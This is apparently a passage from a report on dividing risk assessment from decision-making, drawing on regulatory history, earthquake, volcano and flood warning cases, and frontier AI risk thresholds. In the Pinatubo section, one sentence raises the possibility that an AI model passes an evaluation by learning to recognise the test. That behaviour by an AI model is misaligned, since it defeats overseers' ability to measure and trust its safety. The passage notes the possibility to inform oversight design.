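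The Red Book recommended that agencies keep assessing a risk conceptually distinct from deciding what to do about it, because an assessment loses credibility if people suspect that someone has adjusted the science to suit a policy. But it advised against moving assessment to an organisation outside the regulator, as a bill in Congress proposed. Its committee had surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that administrative separation reduced the influence of policy on the science. Separation could also stop assessors and regulators from talking. Assessors need to know which options the regulator is considering, since each leads to a different level of exposure. The regulator needs to hear directly how weak the evidence is and how far the result depends on assumptions. An outside body might also deliver its assessment late, or in a form the regulator could not use.

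The committee preferred procedural safeguards. Before deciding whether to regulate a substance, an agency would publish an assessment that distinguished the scientific basis for its conclusions from the policy basis. An independent panel would review the assessment, though the agency would not have to accept the panel's criticisms. In an emergency, the agency could act first and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

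Agencies would also follow written guidelines where the science could not settle a question. For example, assessors may know that a chemical gives rats tumours at high doses but not whether it harms people at low ones, so they must make an assumption. According to a later commentary published by the National Academies, a stated policy should govern such choices, with exceptions where the science supports them. Individual assessors and their managers then have less freedom to pick whichever assumption leads to the result they want. In the invented release decision, such a guideline would specify in advance whether and how evaluators may reduce a range of 0.1 to 2 per cent to a single figure.

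The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted the Red Book's principles and says it has continued to use them. Later National Research Council reports revised the idea that scientists should finish their assessment before anyone discusses values. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that the people affected should help decide which harms the analysts study, with discussion and analysis informing each other throughout. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the conceptual distinction between estimating risk and choosing how much to accept, but asked assessors and decision-makers to agree at the start on which options the assessment should compare. Otherwise scientists might spend years measuring a hazard without learning whether any available remedy would reduce it.

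The Red Book's advice assumes that the regulator does not sell the chemicals it assesses. An AI company that assesses its own model has a financial stake in the result, so the case for an outside assessor is much stronger. But the committee's worry about communication still applies, because an outside institute that never learns what release options the company is considering may test for the wrong things.

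The European Union chose the organisational split that the Red Book had advised against. Since 2002 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed risks from food and pesticides, while the European Commission and the member states decide what to allow. A dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate strained this arrangement. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, but in November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency had relied on published studies, including some of commercial weedkillers with other ingredients. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used manufacturers' unpublished studies, which critics regarded as favouring the industry.

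The European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found no critical area of concern but listed several gaps in the data. The member states then twice failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject another renewal, with some large countries abstaining. The Commission renewed the approval for ten years. Separating the two roles made it clear who had estimated the risk and who had accepted it, but did not settle which studies should count. It also let governments avoid an unpopular vote by leaving the decision to the Commission.

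### Scientific advice and reassurance in L'Aquila

In L'Aquila, Italy, officials and scientists failed to separate estimating the risk from choosing how much of it to accept, even in concept. A series of small earthquakes began there in January 2009, and a local man who was not a scientist started issuing his own predictions, according to EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015). On 31 March a government panel of earthquake experts, the Major Risks Commission, met to discuss the danger. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, gave the public a reassuring message. DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial* reports the claim that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure.

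An earthquake on 6 April killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's statements had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

The department may have wanted to reassure the public before it had any advice from the experts. Rosen (2014) describes a wiretap that implicated its head, Guido Bertolaso, in planting the idea that released energy made the city safer and in calling the experts' meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. A court later acquitted Bertolaso.

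"No danger" combined an estimate of the risk with a decision about whether to accept it, which belonged to the residents. A seismologist might fairly call a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major earthquake improbable. For a family in an old stone house, the same chance could be a good reason to spend the night in the car, because the inconvenience is small and the possible loss is enormous. David Wolman, a writer who investigated the trial, argued that scientists who hear "improbable" remember that rare events happen, while other people take it to mean the event won't happen (*Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*, 2014).

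In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He found their risk assessment superficial and inadequate, according to Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016). Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the scientists' lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved a clear causal link. The court cleared all six in 2014. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later but upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

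The acquittals cleared the scientists of criminal liability, but they do not show that the panel communicated well. If the panel had published a written assessment of the kind the Red Book recommended before any official spoke, residents could have compared the experts' findings with the official reassurance. AI evaluators' findings can be misrepresented in a similar way when a company restates "we found no evidence of this ability" as "the model is safe".

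### Who sets the thresholds for frontier models

In some older industries, a public body sets the acceptable risk as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which limits the risk of failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

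AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, and usually define them by what a model can do rather than by the probability of harm. Anterola and colleagues compare the thresholds for cyberattacks. A model can reach OpenAI's "High" level by, for example, automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

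California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The laws specify the size of the harm but not the probability at which it becomes unacceptable. Developers still have to choose that probability, which is more contentious than the size of the harm.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that there is still no single authoritative set. Companies may also not have consulted outsiders about what the thresholds should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 per cent on this point because it found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

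Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit, while leaving companies free to be stricter. For cyberattacks, they would translate each company's wording into expected annual harm. They call their figures illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological risks. Their method would make companies' choices easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide how much expected harm to allow.

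Jackson and colleagues argue that a threshold's legitimacy depends both on its technical soundness and on whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge. Some participants in their workshop wanted developers to produce the first risk model and outside evaluators to test it against independent information. The paper also warns against letting an organisation audit a developer it has previously helped. Wide participation might make a threshold more legitimate, but it could slow agreement and give interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A small expert body could work faster but might struggle to win trust.

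A small group may reasonably estimate the risk, as long as other experts can check its work. Choosing how much risk to accept needs wider participation, but at present a developer can make that choice without asking the people who would suffer from an attack.

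## Assigning warning and response roles before the emergency

Even after someone decides how much risk is acceptable, people still have to measure the danger, warn about it and order a response. An emergency is a bad time to argue about who does what. For natural hazards, the United States, Japan and Iceland have laws that settle much of this division of work. In all three, the body that issues warnings is usually separate from the official who orders an evacuation, but the countries differ in how far a warning commits that official to act.

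### Who does what in three countries

| | United States | Japan | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the hazard | National Weather Service; US Geological Survey for river levels | Japan Meteorological Agency, with river authorities | Icelandic Met Office |
| Warns the public | National Weather Service | Japan Meteorological Agency | Met Office and civil protection police |
| Orders evacuation | Local or state officials, depending on the state | Mayor of the municipality | Police |
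| Main laws | Federal law on weather warnings; state emergency laws | Meteorological Service Act; Disaster Countermeasures Basic Act | Met Office Act and Civil Protection Act, both of 2008 |

American federal law makes the weather service responsible for forecasts and storm warnings but gives it no power to order evacuations. That power comes from state law. In Texas, for example, a mayor or a county judge, the elected head of a county's government, may order people out of a threatened area. This leaves the decision with people who know the local roads and answer to local voters. But it also means that one national service depends on thousands of officials to act on its warnings, and their powers vary and they may never have ordered an evacuation.

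Japan has a similar problem because it has about 1,700 municipalities. Part of its solution is to let only the Meteorological Agency issue weather warnings, with narrow exceptions, so that mayors don't have to choose between rival forecasts. A mayor considering an evacuation can also ask national agencies and the prefecture for advice, and they must give it. If a disaster leaves a municipality unable to function, the prefectural governor decides whether to evacuate.

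Since 2019 Japan has also used a five-level scale that tells residents what to do:

| Level | Who issues it | What residents should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meteorological Agency | Watch for further information |
| 2 | Meteorological Agency | Check hazard maps and escape routes |
| 3 | Municipality | Elderly people and others who need more time leave |
| 4 | Municipality | Everyone in the danger area leaves |
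| 5 | Municipality | Take the safest action still possible, because disaster is imminent or under way |

The agency matches its warnings to these levels so a mayor can see which order to consider, but the mayor can still decide otherwise. Level 4 originally covered both an advisory and a stronger instruction to evacuate. People confused the two, and the government abolished the advisory in 2021.

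Iceland's Met Office monitors earthquakes and volcanoes as well as the weather, and the police run civil protection. The National Commissioner of Police declares one of three phases (uncertainty, alert or emergency) after consulting the local police chief. On 10 November 2023 the Met Office found signs that magma was spreading beneath the town of Grindavík. The police declared an emergency and evacuated nearly 4,000 people that night, although the eruption did not begin until 18 December. So few people are involved that the scientists and the police can talk to each other directly, which a large country could not easily copy.

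Icelandic law goes further for avalanches. After avalanches killed 34 people in two villages in 1995, parliament moved the main responsibility from local authorities to the Met Office. When the office declares a hazard in a mapped zone, people have to leave the buildings there, and local police enforce the evacuation. This is a pre-agreed trigger, a finding that starts a specific response under an existing rule. It saves time and prevents a mayor who would rather wait from delaying the evacuation. But nobody outside the Met Office weighs the downsides of the particular evacuation, so the arrangement suits small zones mapped in advance.

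### Making a warning usable

An accurate warning can still be of little use to the person who has to act on it. Argentina's National Meteorological Service gave a group of decision-makers the same written warning and asked each to draw it on a map of the country without consulting the others. Their maps differed greatly. The service concluded that its text was too technical and that readers could not tell which areas it covered or where the weather would be worst. Between 2018 and 2020, it built a new system with maps, traffic-light colours and published warning thresholds. An AI evaluation institute could easily run the same exercise by giving one of its reports to several executives and asking each separately which kinds of release the findings count against.

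Forecasters can describe a hazard's expected impact as well as the hazard itself. *Connecting Forecast and Warning* (Anderson, Rovins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a flood. The highways department needs to know how deep the water will be on the roads, while a power company needs the probability that it will reach a critical depth at a substation. With this information, each can act without working out what a river level means for it. But tailored warnings cost more to produce and can appear to contradict each other. The forecaster also needs data on roads and substations, which the owners often keep confidential.

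Impact warnings can also mix estimating a risk with choosing how much of it to accept. Many services set a warning level by combining the likelihood of an impact with its severity. According to Anderson and colleagues, following this method strictly would produce far more early warnings of unlikely but severe events than forecasters issue. They hold these warnings back because they think too many would do harm. That may be sensible, but it means forecasters are applying their own action threshold, which the decision authority may not know about.

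Another approach is to place forecasters with the officials who make the decisions. The US weather service sends meteorologists to the command posts of large wildfires, and since 2018 the Japanese agency has sent teams to local disaster headquarters. Officials can ask what a forecast means for their decisions, and forecasters learn which decisions are coming. But this takes skilled people away from forecasting, and a forecaster who works beside a commander for days may start to see the problem as the commander does.

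Outsiders may also suspect that the forecaster has taken sides. In April 1991, Philippine and American scientists monitoring Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, accepted an invitation to work from Clark, an American air base. According to USGS's *Remembering Mount Pinatubo 25 Years Ago*, senior officers there listened to daily briefings. The base also provided helicopters and housing when the American team had almost run out of money. But the two governments were negotiating over the future of the American bases, and some people suspected that the warnings were meant to help the Americans. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, explain that the team therefore gave all its information to the Philippine Office of Civil Defense first, then to the US Air Force. Evaluators working inside an AI company could similarly report their findings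 to an outside body before, or at the same time as, they report them to the company's management.

### Responses that start automatically

Some dangers develop too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. Japanese bullet trains brake automatically when seismometers detect an earthquake's first waves, which travel faster than the ones that do most of the damage. In the great earthquake of March 2011, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed. But a nearby earthquake leaves less time to brake. In 2004, an earthquake in Niigata struck so close to a bullet train that the train derailed before it could stop, though nobody aboard was hurt.

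An automatic response is faster, but it leaves no chance to question the alarm. In January 2018 the Meteorological Agency's software combined the signals of two small earthquakes into one large one, and some trains around Tokyo stopped unnecessarily. This did little harm because the trains could start again within minutes. An automatic evacuation of a city would be much harder to defend, because people can die on the roads and the city cannot undo the disruption.

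An AI training run, like a train, can be stopped and restarted. Developers save copies of the model during training, so they can resume from the last copy and lose mainly time and rented computing power. Someone still has to decide what triggers a pause, just as a railway decides how much earthquake shaking stops a train.

### Pinatubo, 1991

An alert level is a middle option between an automatic stop and a free decision. When it is raised, officials know it is time to carry out a response they have already planned. Pinatubo is a well-documented case in which this only just worked.

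Mount Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. Aeta people living on its slopes noticed them, and a missionary nun took the news to the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) in Manila. The institute recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit, and about 5,000 Aetas moved to camps. But it could not order anyone to leave. Newhall (2021), one of the American scientists there, explains in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn’t* that mayors and provincial governors held the main authority to decide. The volcano stood where three provinces met, and two of the three governorships were in dispute.

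On 13 May the scientists introduced five levels of unrest, because they did not think they could predict an eruption precisely. Civil defence officials and military commanders began to draw up plans loosely tied to the levels. Only the director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, could set the level.

| Level | Stated meaning | Raised | Recommended evacuation radius | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
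| 2 | Magma probably rising; could eventually erupt | 13 May | 10 km | About 5,000, in April |
| 3 | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if the trend continues | 5 June | 10 km | About 10,000 Aetas went to camps |
| 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June | 20 km on the west side, by order of one province | Clark began moving hospital patients |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | 9 June | 20 km on all sides | About 25,000 in total, then 14,500 from Clark on 10 June |

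Large explosions began on 12 June. PHIVOLCS extended the radius to 30 kilometres on 14 June and to 40 during the main eruption the next day. By the evening of 14 June, between 45,000 and 50,000 people were in evacuation camps, in addition to the 14,500 from Clark. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 of the people who escaped would have died had they stayed. They put the death toll at 200 to 300, while Newhall puts it at about 400. Most of the victims died when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon, a danger the warnings had not stressed enough.

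The levels had a practical advantage over a detailed forecast. Punongbayan and colleagues recall that many officials missed the fine points but understood that level 3 called for urgent preparation and that level 4 meant people near the volcano had to leave. The scientists also showed the head of civil defence and the base commanders a diagram with a probability for each possible outcome. The diagram contained more information than the levels, but the scientists never learned whether anyone used it.

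Circular zones had a similar advantage over the hazard map, which followed the valleys that hot ash and mud were likely to take. A regional civil defence director said a circle drawn with a pencil on a string would be the easiest zone to understand. Circles were also easy to enlarge. But they led some people to flee unnecessarily, and transport then ran short for others in real danger.

The scheme also required officials to wait a week after activity declined before lowering the alert from level 4 to 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from 3 to 2. Volcanoes often go quiet shortly before they erupt, and Pinatubo's emissions of sulphur dioxide had fallen sharply by 5 June. Without the waiting period, officials could have sent people home during a brief lull just before an eruption. AI overseers need a similar rule because a model that passes a test it failed last week may have become safer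 or may have learned to recognise the test.

People misunderstood the time frames attached to the levels. Newspapers and the public read "eruption possible within 2 weeks" as a prediction, though it meant only that an eruption might happen. When level 4 had lasted 24 hours without an explosion, the press complained that the scientists had been wrong. One commander thought the same level gave him 24 hours to evacuate Clark.

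PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5 partly because of a lucky mistake. Observers reported a pyroclastic flow, a fast and deadly avalanche of hot ash and gas, but they had misidentified what they saw. An aerial survey corrected the report only after the alert had been raised, and the mistake persuaded more people to leave before the large explosions. Newhall recalls that some of the field scientists thought the move premature. He also believes that Punongbayan might have lost his job if the volcano had not erupted, since a Philippine weather forecaster had lost his for a lesser error. The scheme made one person responsible for the whole decision, which avoided contradictory alerts but gave him a strong personal reason to wait.

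Warnings also reached people unevenly. For *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 residents within a month of the main eruptions. Eighty-six per cent had received an evacuation order, but 30 per cent of those received it two or more days after officials issued it. Only 58 per cent of all respondents evacuated when and as advised. Among the rest, some were waiting for the harvest and others had no transport.

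The same levels caused an overreaction a year later. In July 1992 lava began oozing out quietly, which technically counted as an eruption, so PHIVOLCS declared level 5 but kept the danger zone at 10 kilometres. One municipal council remembered what level 5 had meant in 1991 and ordered evacuations beyond that zone. Tayag and colleagues found that 8 per cent of the 130 people they surveyed outside the zone had received a mistaken evacuation order. PHIVOLCS then redefined level 5 to cover only large explosive eruptions. A trigger for AI could fail in the same way if it describes an ability in general terms and a later model fits the description in a harmless way.

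### What false alarms cost

If the response to a warning is automatic or nearly so, a false alarm wastes money at once. It may also make people less willing to act the next time. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Holding other factors constant, they found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher, and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher, in places where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher.

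The effect was about as large as that of giving people more notice. The weather service therefore could not expect to reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. US forecasters nevertheless became more sparing with their warnings, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they missed more tornadoes and gave less notice as a result.

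Casualty figures cannot show whether any particular person ignored a warning because of earlier false alarms. Experiments can, and they suggest a weaker effect. In one, students managed a town's roads over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. A computer advised them, but different groups received advice based on different thresholds. The advice had these results for anyone who followed it every night:

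| Advises salting at a freezing risk of | Nights it advises salting | False alarms among those nights | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 per cent cut the number of false alarms from 29 to 8, but more than half of the remaining advice to salt was still wrong, and the computer missed nine more freezing nights. The change would have been worthwhile only if it had made people much more willing to follow the advice. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found that a slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference to how often people complied, though very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions. Telling people the probability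 of freezing as well as the advice improved both compliance and the quality of their decisions.

The surveys disagree on whether a county's actual rate of false tornado alarms predicts how residents respond to warnings. Earlier survey work found a link, but *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the rate did not predict whether residents took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. The paper drew on four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the south-eastern United States, where people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Nationally, about 75 per cent of tornado warnings are false alarms.

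False alarms are also only one reason people ignore warnings. In *Can’t act or won’t act?*, Taylor, Siu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,100 people in the UK why they had chosen not to act on a severe weather warning. The most common reason, which 41 per cent selected, was that the warning seemed irrelevant to them, while 18 per cent thought it was inaccurate.

False alarms probably reduce people's willingness to respond, but nobody can say by how much. The students who decided whether to salt imaginary roads had little to lose, and the tornado study may have missed other differences between the places it compared. Neither study matches the situation of an AI executive, who may receive only a few serious warnings and can question the people who wrote them. The executive also loses more from each false alarm than a household that spends twenty minutes in a basement, which could make her less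 patient.

The evidence is firmer on how to word a warning. In another cost-loss experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that flat recommendations to act were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they conveyed false certainty. Giving the probability with the recommendation kept most of the benefits of both. Explaining how the adviser had reached the recommendation did not seem to be an adequate substitute for giving the probability.

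This matters more for AI because it may be rational to hold a release at a risk so low that nearly every hold turns out to be unnecessary, as in the hypothetical release decision. None of these studies tested a false-alarm rate close to that high. Newhall suggests that scientists, officials and citizens should agree in advance on an acceptable level of risk and acknowledge that false alarms and missed events may occur. An AI company and its evaluators could make such an agreement before the first hold, when there is no false alarm yet for either to blame on the other.

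## Measuring the time lost between warning and response

The time from the first warning of a disaster to when the evacuation order reaches the public may include delays before any official hears of the danger and after one gives the order. Journalists often blame officials for the whole gap. To find out whether dividing expertise from authority causes deaths, an investigator first has to separate these delays from the time officials took to decide.

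### Five parts of the elapsed time

- Detection lasts until a person or an instrument notices the danger.
- Assessment lasts until the warning body has worked out what the sign means and issued a warning.
- Transmission lasts until the warning reaches someone entitled to act.
- Decision lasts until that person chooses a response.
- Execution lasts until the alert sounds or people get out.

Handover delay is only the decision part, the time from when the authority receives a usable warning to when it decides. If a warning goes out at 1:00 a.m. and the responsible official sleeps until 4:00 and orders an evacuation at 4:10, the handover delay is ten minutes. The other three hours are transmission time, and the remedy is to have an officer on duty at night rather than to appoint a bolder official.

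The next step is to compare the total with the time available before harm. Suppose a flood will reach a campsite three hours after the river starts to rise upstream, and the campers need 20 minutes to climb to safety, so the alarm must sound within 160 minutes. If detection takes 15 minutes, assessment 20, transmission 90, decision 40 and execution 15, the total is 180 minutes and the alarm comes 20 minutes too late. An instant decision would have saved the campers, but so would cutting transmission from 90 minutes to 60, so it would be unfair to blame only the official who made the decision.

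This suggests testing real cases by setting the decision time to zero, leaving the other parts unchanged, and checking whether the response would have arrived in time.

The time lost depends on when a warning became usable, and that varies with the response. A forecast of extreme rain somewhere in a province may justify closing a university but not emptying a particular street. It also varies with place, because a flood reaches some towns hours before others. After the Kerr County flood, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) compared the notice given at individual river gauges with a goal of 65 minutes. The weather service's parent agency objected that the goal was an average, and that the local office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods that week. The auditors replied that an average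 hides places with far less notice, such as Kerrville, which had an estimated 26 minutes.

### Five fast emergencies

| Case | Deaths | Warning | Order or alert from the authority | Time between them | Arrival of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia, 13 November 1985 | About 23,000 | Hazard map in October; ash from mid-afternoon; main eruption at 9:08 p.m. | No general evacuation of Armero | No order | Armero, about 11:25 p.m. |
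| Chile, 27 February 2010 | About 125 to 180 from the tsunami, depending on the count | About 3:51 a.m. | No national evacuation order; navy cancelled its alert shortly before 5 a.m. | No order | Nearest towns within about half an hour of the 3:34 earthquake |
| Ahr valley, Germany, 14 July 2021 | About 135 | Highest flood warning, 5:17 p.m. | 11:09 p.m. | 5 h 52 min | Upper valley that evening; Sinzig, near the Rhine, in the early hours |
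| Valencia, Spain, 29 October 2024 | 230 in the province | Red weather warning, 7:36 a.m.; flow alert for the Poyo ravine, 6:43 p.m. | 8:11 p.m. | 12 h 35 min, or 1 h 28 min | Ravine overflowing from about 6 p.m. |
| Kerr County, Texas, 4 July 2025 | 117, with 2 missing | Flash flood warning, 1:14 a.m. | County phone message, 5:02 a.m. | 3 h 48 min | Flood stage at Hunt, about 3 a.m. |

Newspapers usually print the figure in the "time between" column. Handover delay accounted for very little of that time in Kerr County, but probably for most of it in the Ahr valley.

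### Warnings that reached nobody, or reached them garbled

The Kerr County forecasters assessed the danger quickly. At 12:56 a.m. one of them wrote on the weather service's messaging platform that merging storms made central Kerr County an area to watch, according to The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026). Eighteen minutes later the service sent a flash flood warning to phones, 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt.

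Forecasters took much longer to reach the county's officials. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that they started telephoning at about 3:38, got through to the sheriff's office at 4:32 and reached the emergency management coordinator at 6:19. Some county officials had no account on the messaging platform. The sheriff told lawmakers he was asleep until 4:20 (Click2Houston's *Kerr County sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods*, 2025). At 4:22 a firefighter asked for an alert through CodeRED, a phone system that usually reaches only people who have signed up for it (KSAT's *Flood timeline*, 2025). City records show that a CodeRED message went out at 5:02 (The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information*, 2025).

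Deciding to send the message and sending it took 42 minutes after the sheriff woke. If both had been instant, the message would still have come 80 minutes after the river passed flood stage at Hunt. It might have helped in Kerrville, where the river did not reach flood stage until about 6:00. So the main causes of the delay were the hour of the night and the lack of anyone on duty to take the warning. The county is still responsible for the delay, because its job included arranging for someone to be awake.

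Early coverage also overstated the time available. The Texas Tribune's *Weather warnings gave officials a 3 hour, 21 minute window* (2025) counted from the first warning to the first reports of flooded road crossings. But the gauge at Hunt passed flood stage only 1 hour and 46 minutes after that warning, and there was no gauge upstream on the river's South Fork, the site of Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp.

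The division of roles did some harm here too. The 1:14 phone message told people not to travel unless they were fleeing a flood-prone area or "under an evacuation order". The weather service had no authority to order an evacuation, and the county hadn't ordered one. Someone who read the message in a dry cabin could reasonably have stayed there. Texas has since passed laws on emergency plans at youth camps and on flood sirens, and the forecast office has filled its vacant post for working with local officials. The office's staff maintain that the vacancy made no difference that night.

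In Chile the warning did reach the authority, but it was unclear. The navy's oceanographic service judged whether a tsunami was coming, and the national emergency office, Onemi, was responsible for alerting the public. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issued a warning 12 minutes after the earthquake. The Chilean navy issued its own a few minutes later, sent Onemi unclear messages and then cancelled the alert. President Michelle Bachelet told the country that no tsunami was expected, and some of the largest waves came ashore after that.

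An instant decision could have saved people hit by the later waves, but it would have done less for those in the path of the first waves, who had half an hour at most. Most people on the coast ran uphill without waiting for an order because they knew that strong shaking could mean a tsunami. On Robinson Crusoe Island, a 12-year-old girl rang the village bell after a relative on the mainland telephoned about the earthquake.

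The two-agency arrangement made matters worse because Onemi waited for the navy to confirm a tsunami that the shaking had already made likely. But a single agency that misjudged the sea-level evidence in the same way would also have cancelled the alert. Prosecutors charged officials from both bodies, and the case ended in 2016 with compensation for victims' families and no verdict. Chile replaced Onemi with a new disaster service in 2023. It also now evacuates the coast after strong shaking, before anyone has confirmed a tsunami, so the first decision no longer depends on one agency hearing from another.

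### Officials who had the warning and waited

In the Ahr valley, a state environment office forecast river levels and the district administration decided whether to evacuate. The office issued its highest warning at 5:17 p.m. The district told people within 50 metres of the river to leave at 11:09 p.m. By then, the upper valley had been under water for hours. Twelve residents of a home for disabled people in Sinzig, far downstream, died later that night. The zero-delay test gives different results for the two places. An order at 5:30 p.m. might have reached the upper villages just in time, if people had believed it, but Sinzig would have had most of the night to evacuate.

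The district had some excuse for its delay. In the afternoon the office predicted a level of about 5 metres at Altenahr, then lowered the figure to about 4 in the early evening before raising it again. A tired official might have seen the lower figure as a reason to wait, though even 4 metres was above the highest level the gauge had ever recorded.

A faster order would also have needed better delivery. *Learning from the past in moving to the future* (Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of the flooded German regions in which 29 to 35 per cent of respondents said they had received no warning. Of those who had been warned, 85 per cent did not expect very severe flooding and 46 per cent did not know what to do.

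Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the district administrator and closed the case in 2024. They found serious faults in the district's disaster organisation but could not prove that a better response would have saved particular people. A criminal court needs that proof, whereas somebody redesigning the system only needs to know that an earlier order would probably have saved some people. Germany began sending alerts to every phone in an affected area in 2023, and Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes the valley, opened a dedicated disaster protection office in 2025.

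The delay in Valencia is harder to measure because investigators can count it from several points. The state weather agency, AEMET, issued a red warning at 7:36 a.m., and the regional government sent its phone alert about twelve and a half hours later, at 8:11 p.m. The red warning was certainly enough for a simple precaution, since the University of Valencia stopped all activity at around noon (Orain's *Year of dana everything failed the chronology of the day* (2025)). But it did not identify the ravine that would flood the towns south of the city.

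According to a chronology by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024), the river authority emailed the region at 4:13 p.m. to say that the flow in the Poyo ravine was 28.7 cubic metres a second and falling. Its next flow notice, at 6:43 p.m., gave 1,686 cubic metres a second, about 59 times as much. In between, the authority's automatic system sent seven emails about heavy rain at Chiva and along the ravine, but none gave the flow. The ministry oversees both the river authority and AEMET, so it had an interest in showing that they had warned in time, yet its chronology shows two and a half hours without a flow notice while the flood was building.

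The regional government's emergency call centre received 2,438 calls between 5 and 6 p.m., and its overwhelmed technicians failed to tell their superiors that the ravine was overflowing, according to Ara's *The head of 112 assures that at 18:35 they already studied sending*. Officials at the crisis meeting were preoccupied with the Forata dam, on a different river, and had decided by 6:36 to send an alert. But in video from the meeting, the head of emergencies admitted that the ravine worried her most, according to TodoAlicante's *Judge Receives Remaining Videos from Cecopi* (2025).

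The alert then took another 95 minutes. An emergency official, Jorge Suárez, testified that he had drafted a text by 5:45. He said it was held up by doubts about wording, a video call with mayors and corrections to the Spanish and Valencian versions (Rallo (2025), in *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*). A technician told the judge that the regional interior minister, Salomé Pradas, had ordered that nothing go out until she approved it, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*. The 95 minutes were slow execution if the decision came at 6:36, but handover delay if it came only with Pradas's approval. A court may need to settle which it was, but the design fault is the same either way, since people were still editing and approving an emergency message that they could have prepared months earlier.

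Sending the first draft at once would not necessarily have saved the towns on the ravine. Officials had the Forata dam in mind, so an early alert might have gone only to towns on that dam's river. An instant response to the 6:43 email would have reached people about 90 minutes sooner, but the ravine had been overflowing since about 6:00. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz, nevertheless considered the deaths avoidable, though not the damage. She called the alert "notably late" and faulted it for advising only against travel, when many victims died at home, in garages or on the street (La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025)).

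Carlos Mazón, the regional president, announced his resignation in November 2025. A parliamentary inquiry was still calling witnesses in June 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), so the findings on responsibility may change.

At Nevado del Ruiz, the authorities had weeks to decide whether to evacuate Armero, a town of nearly 30,000. In October 1985 scientists published a hazard map that showed the town in the path of volcanic mudflows. An evacuation would have been expensive, and officials feared paying for one that proved unnecessary. When ash fell on the town on 13 November, local radio urged people to stay calm. The main eruption melted part of the summit's ice cap just after 9 p.m., and the mud took more than two hours to reach Armero. Many residents could have walked to higher ground in that time.

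Bad weather hid the summit that night and cut Armero's electricity, so part of the last two hours was lost because the eruption was hard to detect and warnings were hard to send. But those problems mattered so much only because the authorities had put off the decision to evacuate until the volcano was erupting. Colombia set up a national disaster system in 1988. The United States created a team to help other countries monitor dangerous volcanoes, and the team sent scientists to Pinatubo six years after Armero.

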